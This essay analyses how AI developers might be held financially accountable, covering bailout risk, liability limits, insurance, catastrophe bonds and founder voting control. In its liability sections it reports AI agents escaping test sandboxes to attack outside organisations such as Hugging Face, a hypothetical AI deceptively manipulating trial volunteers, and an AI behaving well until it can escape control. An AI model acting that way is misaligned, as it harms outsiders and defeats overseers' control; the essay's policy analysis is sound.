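Because the lending is spread across these groups, no single group has to absorb all the losses, but few people can tell how much each would lose. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that the Bank of England warned in July that AI companies' debt was becoming more complex and opaque. Lenders who don't know who else is in trouble may stop lending to everyone, which is roughly what happened in 2008.

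### Whether rivals make a rescue unnecessary

Albergotti thinks it is a mistake to compare AI companies to banks. In his view, a technology company is a group of talented people, and its failure is useful because it sends them to other companies. This nearly happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the board fired Altman and almost all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft.

An AI company's failure would probably hurt its customers less than the failure of an uninsured bank. If OpenAI closed, most ChatGPT users could switch to Claude or Gemini within days, provided those services had enough computing power. The data centres would also survive a bankruptcy, and OpenAI could keep running while a court reorganised its debts. When a bank without deposit insurance fails, its customers may lose their savings and be unable to pay their bills.

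Governments have often rescued companies to protect their creditors and suppliers. The US government rescued AIG, an insurer with plenty of competitors, because banks around the world had bought protection from it against losses on their investments. General Motors had even closer rivals, but in December 2008 the chief executive of one of them, Ford, asked Congress to help General Motors and Chrysler because a collapse could have bankrupted the parts suppliers that all three shared. The government put about $50 billion into General Motors and lost about $11 billion of it. General Motors' old shareholders got almost nothing, and its chief executive had to resign.

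OpenAI's suppliers could be in a similar position. Warren's letter lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave among OpenAI's partners. Slashdot's *Is OpenAI Becoming 'Too Big to Fail'?* quotes Wall Street Journal columnist Tim Higgins on the fear that the company's many complicated deals have made it a risk to the whole economy. If OpenAI alone failed, rivals would probably rent much of its unused computing power, and the suppliers might lose fairly little. But if it failed because demand for AI had fallen short of expectations across the industry, the suppliers would have no one to rent the spare data centres to.

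So Sacks's reply holds if one company fails, but not if several fail at once. The economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer call the second case "too many to fail". When one bank fails, others can buy it, but when many fail together, nobody has the money to buy them and the government steps in. Banks that expect this have a reason to make the same bets as each other. AI developers may have a similar reason to do the same, although takeovers after a crash could leave fewer developers.

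Governments also have a national security reason to rescue an AI company, which doesn't apply to a bank or a car maker. Albergotti quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who says bailouts are the natural result if politicians believe that losing an AI race to China would be a catastrophe. A government that relied on one developer's models for defence might rescue that developer even if its failure would do little economic harm.

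### Whether a promise not to rescue is believable

A government can easily promise not to rescue an AI company's lenders before the company is in trouble, but the promise is hard to keep if a rescue would cost less than letting them lose their money. Suppose that repaying the lenders would cost $60 billion, and that not repaying them would start a recession costing $300 billion. When the company failed, the government would have a strong reason to repay them despite its promise. Lenders can work this out in advance, so the promise may not change the interest rate they charge. If the recession would cost only $30 billion, lenders could believe the promise, but they would have little reason to expect a rescue even without it.

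American policymakers changed their minds about bailouts within days in 2008. Officials let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt on 15 September, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion the next day. On 29 September the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue plan. Share prices fell by almost 9% that day, and four days later the House passed an amended version.

The House resolution wouldn't prevent something similar. Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, notes that it isn't binding and would leave existing laws on federal assistance unchanged. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Waters is likely to chair the committee that oversees banks, according to Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*. But a frightened Congress could repeal even a binding law.

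The law already makes some rescues harder. Since 2010, it has barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans designed for a single company or lending to insolvent ones. But the Fed can still lend to a whole group of companies in a crisis. In 2023, the government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, including for deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit. It did not protect the bank's shareholders and bondholders.

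The resolutions may still do some good. In the data-centre example, the project went ahead only if lenders thought there was at least a 26% chance of a rescue. A public commitment that lowered their estimate from 30% to 20% would stop the project, even if nobody believed the commitment completely. It would also make breaking the promise more politically damaging. In a severe crash, governments would still most likely let the shareholders of AI companies lose their money but protect some of the lenders.

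The promise would be more believable if regulators acted beforehand to limit the damage a failure could cause. They could require banks and insurers to hold more of their own money against AI loans. Casar and Waters also want more disclosure of AI debts and of the deals between technology companies and their lenders, which would help regulators find dangerous exposures early.

They would also help households directly in a crash, with payments and job programmes. Asad Ramzanali argues in Tech Policy Press' *What to do if the AI bubble bursts* that in 2008 the government rescued companies and banks, but not people. Helping people who lose their jobs makes it more bearable to let an AI company fail, and it doesn't encourage more lending because it doesn't repay the company's lenders. However, the House resolution would also give pension funds priority in bankruptcies, which could bring back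 part of the guarantee where those funds are the lenders.

### Public shareholdings

If the public may have to pay for AI's failures, it seems fair for the public to share in the successes. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would own shares in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens (Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares and wanted other leading developers to do the same. Anthropic had stayed out of the plan in June.

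At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. Existing shareholders would pay for it, since each of their holdings would shrink by 5%. They could still gain if having the government as a partner raised the company's value by more than 5.3%, because the remaining 95% would then be worth more than the whole company had been. Lighter regulation, government contracts or the hope of a rescue might have that effect. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want public stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

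Other versions would transfer much more. Altman has separately suggested that companies above a certain size should hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. A fund that kept all the shares would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. Senator Sanders's tax would take half at once. Companies could profit little from either transfer, though both would reduce the reward for founding a successful company.

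A small stake covers little of the cost of a guarantee. In the data-centre example, the guarantee costs taxpayers $42 million on average, while 5% of the owner's share of a success would bring them about $2.6 million. Taxpayers would need 82% to break even. The owner would then keep only $9 million on average, the same as without the guarantee, and wouldn't build the data centre. Charging the full price for a guarantee therefore removes the bad incentive, but a company would have little reason to accept one at that price.

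A government that owned shares in an AI company would probably be somewhat more likely to rescue it. Suppose a rescue that cost $100 billion would restore a failing OpenAI to a value of $600 billion. A government with a 5% stake would then hold shares worth $30 billion, which would offset part of the cost. If the shares were in accounts that citizens could see, voters would also notice when they became worthless. A fund that owned thousands of companies, as OpenAI proposes, would lose much less if any one of them failed.

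The stake could also affect safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. An independent fund without voting rights would reduce this conflict, but politicians would still know that a strict decision could lower the value of the public's shares.

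A government could instead wait and take over AI companies only if they fail. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning them into national laboratories under democratic control. The shareholders would lose their investment, and the public would keep the models and the expertise. But if the government also repaid the companies' debts in full, lenders would have no more reason to be careful than if it had guaranteed their loans. If the government bought the assets from a bankruptcy court, the lenders would bear their own losses, but anyone the companies had injured would have to compete with them for the proceeds.

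## Whether AI developers would pay for harm to outsiders

Unlike a lender, a patient whose hospital shuts down after an AI-run cyberattack never negotiated terms with the developer and can only sue for compensation afterwards. The threat of lawsuits should make developers more careful, but it deters them less when the harm could exceed everything they own.

### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can't lose more than its $1 trillion, so its expected payment is only $10 billion. If it removed the risk for $20 billion, society would be far better off, but its shareholders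 would lose $10 billion on average.

If a company has assets worth A and a probability p of causing harm H, it generally has a financial reason to spend up to p times the smaller of A and H on removing the risk.

| What the responsible company owns | Expected payment | Would it spend $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | No |
| $3 trillion | $30 billion | Yes |
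| $10 trillion | $100 billion | Yes |

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses two disasters to illustrate the scale of possible harm. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for the estimated $125 billion of damage caused by Hurricane Katrina, but no company could pay the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States.

Once the harm exceeds what the developer owns, liability also gives the developer no financial reason to limit further damage. A safeguard that cut the damage from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would save society $50 billion on average and save the developer nothing. Halving the chance of the disaster would be worth $5 billion to the developer, so liability still gives it a weak reason to prevent the largest disasters.

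The table favours concentration, since the $3 trillion company would buy the precaution and the $1 trillion company wouldn't. But a larger company can also spend more on avoiding liability, by hiring better lawyers and lobbying for a legal cap on damages. It can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with only $50 billion in assets. Limited liability would then usually protect the parent, so the group would have the same incentives as the company in the first row of the table.

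Victims would probably collect less than the table implies. A company's market value depends on its future profits, which would shrink after a disaster that discredited its models. Victims might get a few hundred billion dollars from a company that had been worth $1 trillion. Its shareholders would still lose the full trillion, so the shortfall reduces compensation more than deterrence.

The calculation also assumes that victims always sue and win. If they had a 30% chance of doing so, the developer's expected payment would fall from $10 billion to $3 billion. Some victims may not know that anything has happened. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how three of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The first break-ins were in April, but Anthropic found them only in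 late July, after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to check its records. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

### Suits against AI developers at the end of 2026

For most injuries, American law has traditionally required victims to prove negligence. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, written during the debate over a 2024 California bill, explains that this is hard in AI cases because the victim has to show that the developer skipped an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that users could get round the safeguards. In car accident cases, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. Weil expects them to be equally reluctant to ask whether a developer should have built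 the model at all.

Claimants have since tried other routes, with mixed results. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over false statements that ChatGPT had generated about him. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose teenage son had killed himself argue that a Character.AI chatbot was a defective product. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several similar ones. California now bars developers from arguing in court that they aren't liable because the AI acted on its own. A European Union directive that makes producers liable for defective software without proof of negligence is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, though victims will still have to show that the software was defective.

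The largest group of pending cases concerns OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against it under laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and collecting children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida brought a similar suit in June. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, many of which California's courts have combined into one proceeding.

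OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry and that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a similar legal approach won $942 million from Meta. That is less than two days of Meta's 2025 revenue.

These suits show that states can sue AI developers under laws that predate chatbots. But consumer-protection law mostly concerns what a company told its customers, so it does not easily cover harm to someone who never used the product.

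California's own suit is closer to the problem of harm to outsiders. The state sued on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026) over OpenAI agents that escaped from a testing environment in July and attacked other companies. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

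California argues that outsiders shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and for public nuisance, a claim governments have long used against things like pollution. It wants a court to order the company to fix the danger and pay penalties.

The order could matter more than the penalties. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If it counted one misleading statement to each of a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Either way, the money would go to the government, not the victims.

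A separate class action seeks to hold OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face attack under California's computer crime law. The companies seem unsure how such cases will end. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share sale (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

### The September 2026 White House accord

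On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page safety accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
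- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

None of the accord's four layers commits a company to pay anyone it harms, and nobody can enforce the accord directly. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

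Regulators might still be able to use the promises against a company that breaks them. A day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Brinsa argues that voluntary safety statements could become evidence in cases like this. The state suits against OpenAI already cite its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A company that announced an outside audit and never held one could face a similar charge.

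This enforcement is weak because it punishes a company for misleading people, and a company that promises little is hard to accuse of that. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it much harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that reducing the risks would take strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

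### Strict liability and damages for near misses

Weil proposes strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm their models cause even if they took reasonable care. American law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Negligence law gives a developer little reason to be more careful than the accepted standard, whereas strict liability gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the payments it avoids. Weil thinks this incentive matters especially in AI, because nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful models safe, and following best practice may not be enough.

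Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, however. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that something much worse could have happened. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. A court would make the company compensate the people harmed and also pay damages for the risk that a similarly deceptive system would cause a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

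In the earlier example, $9 trillion of the $10 trillion harm would go unpaid. If developers typically had 1,000 near misses for every such disaster, extra damages of $9 billion for each near miss would make up the difference. If there were only ten, the extra damages for each would have to be $900 billion, nearly everything the developer owns. With fewer than nine, the developer couldn't pay enough even by giving up the whole company. Weil accepts that his proposal depends on frequent warnings. An AI system that behaved well until it could escape human control might give none.

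American courts may also lack the power to award such sums. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual damages. If the people in the drug trial won $20 million, the company would probably have to pay at most about $180 million in punitive damages, a fiftieth of the $9 billion. A legislature could try to avoid this limit by taxing dangerous models directly, but officials would have to estimate the risk before anything had gone wrong.

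The developer would pay for the harm under Weil's plan, and its customers would bear part of the cost through higher prices. Victims and their lawyers would do most of the monitoring, and only after someone had been hurt. The plan would also miss some indirect harms. If one company published research that helped its rivals catch up, and a rival then rushed out a dangerous model, the victims couldn't realistically sue the first company.

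Critics say that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that it would do so only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This is mostly right, but it assumes that developers can collect most of the benefits from their customers. Suppose a model would bring society $50 billion of benefits and $20 billion of expected harm, but competition lets the developer keep only $10 billion. Releasing the model would benefit society overall, but strict liability would stop it. Grants or prizes for useful models could close part of this gap.

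### Making rivals share the cost

Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to how risky it was, judged by a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. He modelled this on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

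Suppose there are five developers, each worth $1 trillion, and one of them has the model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Victims could now collect up to $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The responsible developer's own expected payment would still be $10 billion, so it would have no financial reason to spend $20 billion on the precaution. But each of its four rivals would also expect to lose $10 billion, so they could pay for the precaution at $5 billion each and lose less than they would without it.

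The proposal therefore gives the companies that best understand frontier AI a reason to monitor each other. Friedman expects them to agree on common safety standards, share safety research and pay for outside audits. They might also insure each other through a jointly owned company, as many large American law firms do, and offer better cover to members that take more precautions.

The rivals would face the same free-rider problem as small shareholders. No single rival would spend $20 billion to avoid a $10 billion loss, and each would prefer the other three to pay. They would also need access to a competitor's secrets and a way to make that competitor change course. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate. But dominant companies with a legal right to set common standards could use them to keep newcomers out.

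Sharing the cost might also encourage some developers to take more risk, since others would pay part of the bill. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He also considers an exception for a company whose collapse would be dangerous, perhaps because it was close to a safety breakthrough or foreign competitors might buy its assets. That exception would bring back much of the too-big-to-fail problem.

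The proposal would let victims collect from the whole industry without concentrating control through mergers, so five separate companies would still make their own decisions. But one developer's error could bankrupt all five, including the careful ones. A government that needed AI for defence would be unlikely to let that happen, and taxpayers might end up paying. As Friedman points out, the proposal also depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely hold the first developer liable, its rivals face little risk of having to pay.

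### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to have insurance before they release a frontier model, just as most countries require drivers to have it. The developer would pay the premiums, and the insurer would pay victims up to the policy's limit. An insurer that expected to pay would have a reason to inspect the developer, charge less for good precautions and refuse to cover reckless plans.

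The main obstacle is the amount of cover needed. Suppose the law required $500 billion of cover on top of what the $1 trillion developer owned. A fair premium for a 1% risk would be $5 billion, which would raise the developer's expected cost from $10 billion to $15 billion. It still wouldn't spend $20 billion on the precaution. Making the precaution worthwhile would take at least $1 trillion of cover, but all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had only about $700 billion of capital in 2024, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes.

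Insurers may not want even the smaller risks. In 2025, several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

Where insurers do offer cover, it makes some customers more careful. Underground fuel tanks, for example, can leak into drinking water. When a state fund in Michigan stopped paying for clean-ups, tank owners had to buy private insurance at prices that depended on how risky their tanks were. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in a 2011 study that this reduced leaks by more than 20%.

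Other kinds of insurance have done less. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell and buy directors' insurance, which covers executives when shareholders sue them. Their *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) reported that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz looked at many types of insurance in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) and also doubted that insurers do much to make their customers safer.

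The difference probably comes from how well insurers understand the risk. They know what makes a fuel tank leak and have records of thousands of leaks. They have no such records for AI disasters, and judging a developer's safety is more like judging a company's management than inspecting a tank. Insurance may therefore work fairly well for common AI accidents, such as faulty medical advice, long before it works for catastrophes.

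The nuclear industry offers a closer comparison, because it combines insurance with shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, each American nuclear plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors have to contribute, but their liability ends once the total reaches about $16 billion. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the Fukushima disaster at roughly $150 billion, so the American scheme would have paid for about a tenth of it.

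After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators realised that one company's mistake could close the whole industry. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. The industry's jointly owned insurer considers those grades when it sets premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how chief executives saw each other's grades at private meetings and how embarrassment pushed the worst performers to improve.

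But Rees also found that the institute relied on the government regulator behind it. The institute criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success, until the regulator ordered the plant to close in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American plants over the following decades, but government rules also became stricter, so it is hard to tell how much insurance contributed. The nuclear record partly supports Friedman's idea that rivals can monitor each other, provided a regulator can shut one of them down.

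### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds use investors' money, instead of insurers', to pay for disasters. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of them. The money goes into a separate account, and the developer pays investors interest for, say, three years. If a specified disaster happens in that time, the money goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back. Because the money is in the account from the start, victims would receive it even if the developer went bankrupt.

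Governments and insurers already use catastrophe bonds for storms and earthquakes. Jamaica received $150 million from one after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. With AI, if the interest rate on one developer's bonds rose well above the rates on its rivals' bonds, the public would also learn that investors thought that developer was more dangerous.

Roughly $50 billion of catastrophe bonds exist, a small market for this purpose. Investors like them partly because hurricanes have little to do with share prices. An AI disaster might well cause a stock market crash, so investors would demand more interest to take the risk.

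The terms would also be hard to write. A hurricane's air pressure is easy to measure, but people may argue for years about whether an AI model caused a cyberattack. In 2017, the World Bank sold pandemic bonds with conditions so complicated that they paid out only in April 2020, well after Covid-19 had spread around the world.

Bondholders would also be weaker monitors than insurers. Each would own a small part of the bond issue among many other investments, and none could inspect the developer or cancel the bond before it matured. A developer that became careless would face worse terms only when it next needed to sell bonds.

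### Harm that nobody can sue over

All these schemes need survivors, a working court or trustee, and money that still has value. Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, or over a catastrophe that disabled the legal system. The same would apply if AI helped someone take over a country, since the new ruler would control the courts. Governments can usually refuse to be sued, so liability would do little to restrain a state that ran its own dangerous project.

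Of these measures, only near-miss damages try to charge developers for such disasters in advance, and they fail if near misses are rare. Weil accepts that a government might then have to approve models before release, as it approves medicines. A developer would need permission to take the risk, however much money it had. Dario Amodei has proposed testing, compulsory waits and a power to block training, which would work in a similar way if Congress enacted them.

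Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that safety rules work better when those who cause harm couldn't pay for it or might never be sued, and that liability works better when companies know more about the danger than regulators do. Both conditions apply to frontier AI developers, so regulators who decide on releases would need people inside the companies who can see what the developers see. Liability could still cover the many smaller harms that a developer can pay for.

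## Whether people who control AI companies can be removed for bad decisions

When a company is fined or loses in court, its shareholders mostly pay. The penalty may not change how the company makes decisions unless shareholders, or a board acting for them, can dismiss the person who made the bad one. At several of the largest AI companies, that person or a fellow founder also holds most of the shareholder votes.

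### The control wedge

Suppose a founder has 51% of the votes in a company but only 10% of its profits. She makes the company use chips from a start-up she owns. The chips are so poor that the company loses $10 billion, while her start-up makes $2 billion. Her share of the company's loss is $1 billion, so she ends up $1 billion ahead. The other shareholders lose $9 billion, but they can't remove her because they have only 49% of the votes.

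If she had been entitled to 51% of the profits, the chips would have cost her $5.1 billion and she would have bought better ones. In general, a controlling owner with a share a of the profits gains from a decision that costs the company L and brings her a private benefit B whenever

B > a × L

so the largest loss she would accept for the company is B/a.

| Founder's share of profits | Largest company loss that a $2 billion private benefit would justify |
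|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion |
| 51% | $3.9 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion |
| 3% | $67 billion |

The private benefit to a founder might be something other than money, such as political influence or being the first to build an AI more capable than any human.

When a company gives its founder a larger share of the votes than of the stock, it usually does so by issuing her shares with ten votes each. If everyone else's shares carry one vote, she needs 9.1% of the shares for a majority of the votes. If half of the other shares carry no votes, she needs 4.8%.

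The gap between voting power and ownership explains self-dealing better than honest mistakes. A founder who overestimates demand for AI loses her $1 billion and gets nothing in return, so she has a strong reason to be careful. But if she is wrong, nobody can overrule her, and she can make the same mistake again.

### What happens to companies under founder control

In *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (1988), Morck, Shleifer and Vishny studied 371 of the largest American companies using data from 1980. They measured performance by Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Q rose by roughly 0.3 as the directors' combined stake rose from zero to 5%, fell by about as much between 5% and 25%, and rose slightly beyond that.

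The paper's explanation is that two effects compete. A larger stake gives directors more reason to care about the company's value, but it also gives them more votes to protect themselves. The second effect seems stronger for stakes in the middle range. However, the data cover only one year, and successful companies may simply give their directors more shares. Among older companies, Q was also lower when a founding family member was in charge.

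In most companies, votes and profits come together, so their effects are hard to separate. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) avoided this problem by studying American companies whose shares carried unequal votes between 1995 and 2002. On average, insiders at these companies had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the profits. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger share of the profits and less when they had a larger share of the votes, as expected from the control wedge.

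Companies don't choose unequal votes at random, so Gompers and colleagues also predicted that choice from facts that shouldn't affect a company's value directly, such as whether it was named after a person. The resulting estimates were similar but no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* that the more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the equity, the more chief executives were paid and the more often acquisitions reduced the company's value. Investors also put a lower value on each dollar of cash the company held, which suggests they expected the insiders to waste some of it.

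There is also good evidence on the other side. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that companies run by their founders spent more on research. An investor who held shares in all such companies in his sample from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the usual benchmarks by 8.3% a year, or 4.4% after allowing for industry and other differences. But many of these founders had no special voting rights, so the results may not apply to founders who can't be removed.

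The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if the benefit of founder control fades. *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that American companies with unequal votes were initially worth more than similar companies with equal votes, but on average the advantage disappeared six to nine years after listing. The gap between founders' share of the votes and their share of the equity also tended to widen, because founders sold shares while keeping their votes. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) likewise found that ageing companies with unequal votes became less efficient and less innovative than their counterparts with equal votes.

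One remedy is a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set period. Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, examined 157 companies that had listed with unequal votes over 15 years, 71 with a sunset clause and 86 without. The two groups were worth about the same two years after listing, but after seven or more years the companies without a clause were worth significantly less. The groups are small, and founders who accept a sunset clause may differ in other ways, but the timing of this gap is consistent with the other studies.

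Google listed in 2004 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2012, so both are well past the point where the benefit typically disappears. Both have done extremely well since, so the average isn't conclusive for any single company.

All of these studies measure value to shareholders. By that standard, a founder would fail if she used her votes to delay a profitable but dangerous AI model, and might succeed if she rushed it out.

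### Who can dismiss the chief executive

| Company | Chief executive | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | Sundar Pichai | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes between them |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | Musk, with a majority of the votes |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
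| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A board whose majority a trust can appoint |

Meta's 2025 proxy statement, which tells shareholders what they will vote on, warns that Zuckerberg can decide the election of directors by himself, though he owns only about 13% of the company. Proposals to give every share one vote fail even though they regularly win most of the votes he doesn't hold.

Between September 2021 and November 2022, Meta's shares lost about three quarters of their value, partly because investors thought Mark Zuckerberg was spending far too much on virtual reality. A chief executive without special votes might well have lost the job. Zuckerberg stayed and cut 21,000 jobs, and the shares more than recovered. But the virtual reality division continued to lose money, about $77 billion in total from 2021 to 2025. Zuckerberg's own share of that loss was about $10 billion, so he was risking his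 own money as well as other shareholders'. The episode supports founder control if judged by the share price, but not if judged by the division's losses.

Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, could replace its chief executive, Pichai, if they agreed. He also owns only a tiny part of the company, so he is probably the easiest of the five to remove. Nobody can remove Page and Brin, although they own only a little over a tenth of Alphabet, which has issued shares with no votes for more than a decade.

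Before SpaceX bought xAI and went public, Musk owned about 42% of it and had nearly 80% of the votes. The company sold a stake of only about 5% to the public in June, far too little to end his majority. The gap between his votes and his ownership is smaller than Zuckerberg's, and he bears much more of any loss, but outside shareholders have no more power to remove him than Meta's have to remove Zuckerberg.

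OpenAI has no controlling shareholder, and Altman had no shares in it when it restructured in October 2025. According to OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation started with about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. That power doesn't shrink when OpenAI sells more shares. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model.

This check is weaker in practice than on paper because nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business. If the business's board failed to notice a bad decision, mostly the same people would have to notice it at the Foundation. An agreement with Delaware's attorney general required a little more separation between the two boards within a year.

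Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the company's board, and the board can dismiss Amodei. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public elects them.

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. That protects investors if the trustees behave foolishly. It also means the trust could be weakest when it matters most, which is when it opposes something nearly all the shareholders want. The trust has never tried to remove a chief executive, so its power is untested.

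### What Delaware law now allows

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decide what directors and controlling owners owe to other shareholders. These courts can't usually remove a founder, but they can make her pay for self-dealing. Recent changes to Delaware law make such payments less likely.

In the chip example, the company's shareholders could sue over the deal. Under a 2024 ruling, the founder could avoid a court's full review of whether the deal was fair only if both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the outside shareholders had approved it. In March 2025 Delaware passed a law, SB 21, under which either approval is enough unless the deal takes the company private. She can now rely on the committee's approval alone, even though her own votes elected its members. The law presumes that directors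 are independent if they meet the stock exchange's criteria.

SB 21 also narrows who counts as a controlling shareholder. Someone without a majority of the votes now counts only if they have at least a third of the votes and real power over management. In January 2024, a Delaware judge had treated Musk as controlling Tesla with about 22% of the votes and cancelled his pay package, worth about $56 billion. The state's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.

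Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation to Texas soon after the first ruling. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. When SpaceX listed, a 3% stake was worth about $53 billion.

Supporters of SB 21 said that Delaware had to act because companies were leaving, and that reviewing every deal in court mostly enriched lawyers. They have a point, since a truly independent committee can protect shareholders more cheaply than a trial can. But the founder chooses the board that appoints the committee, so the committee may not be independent.

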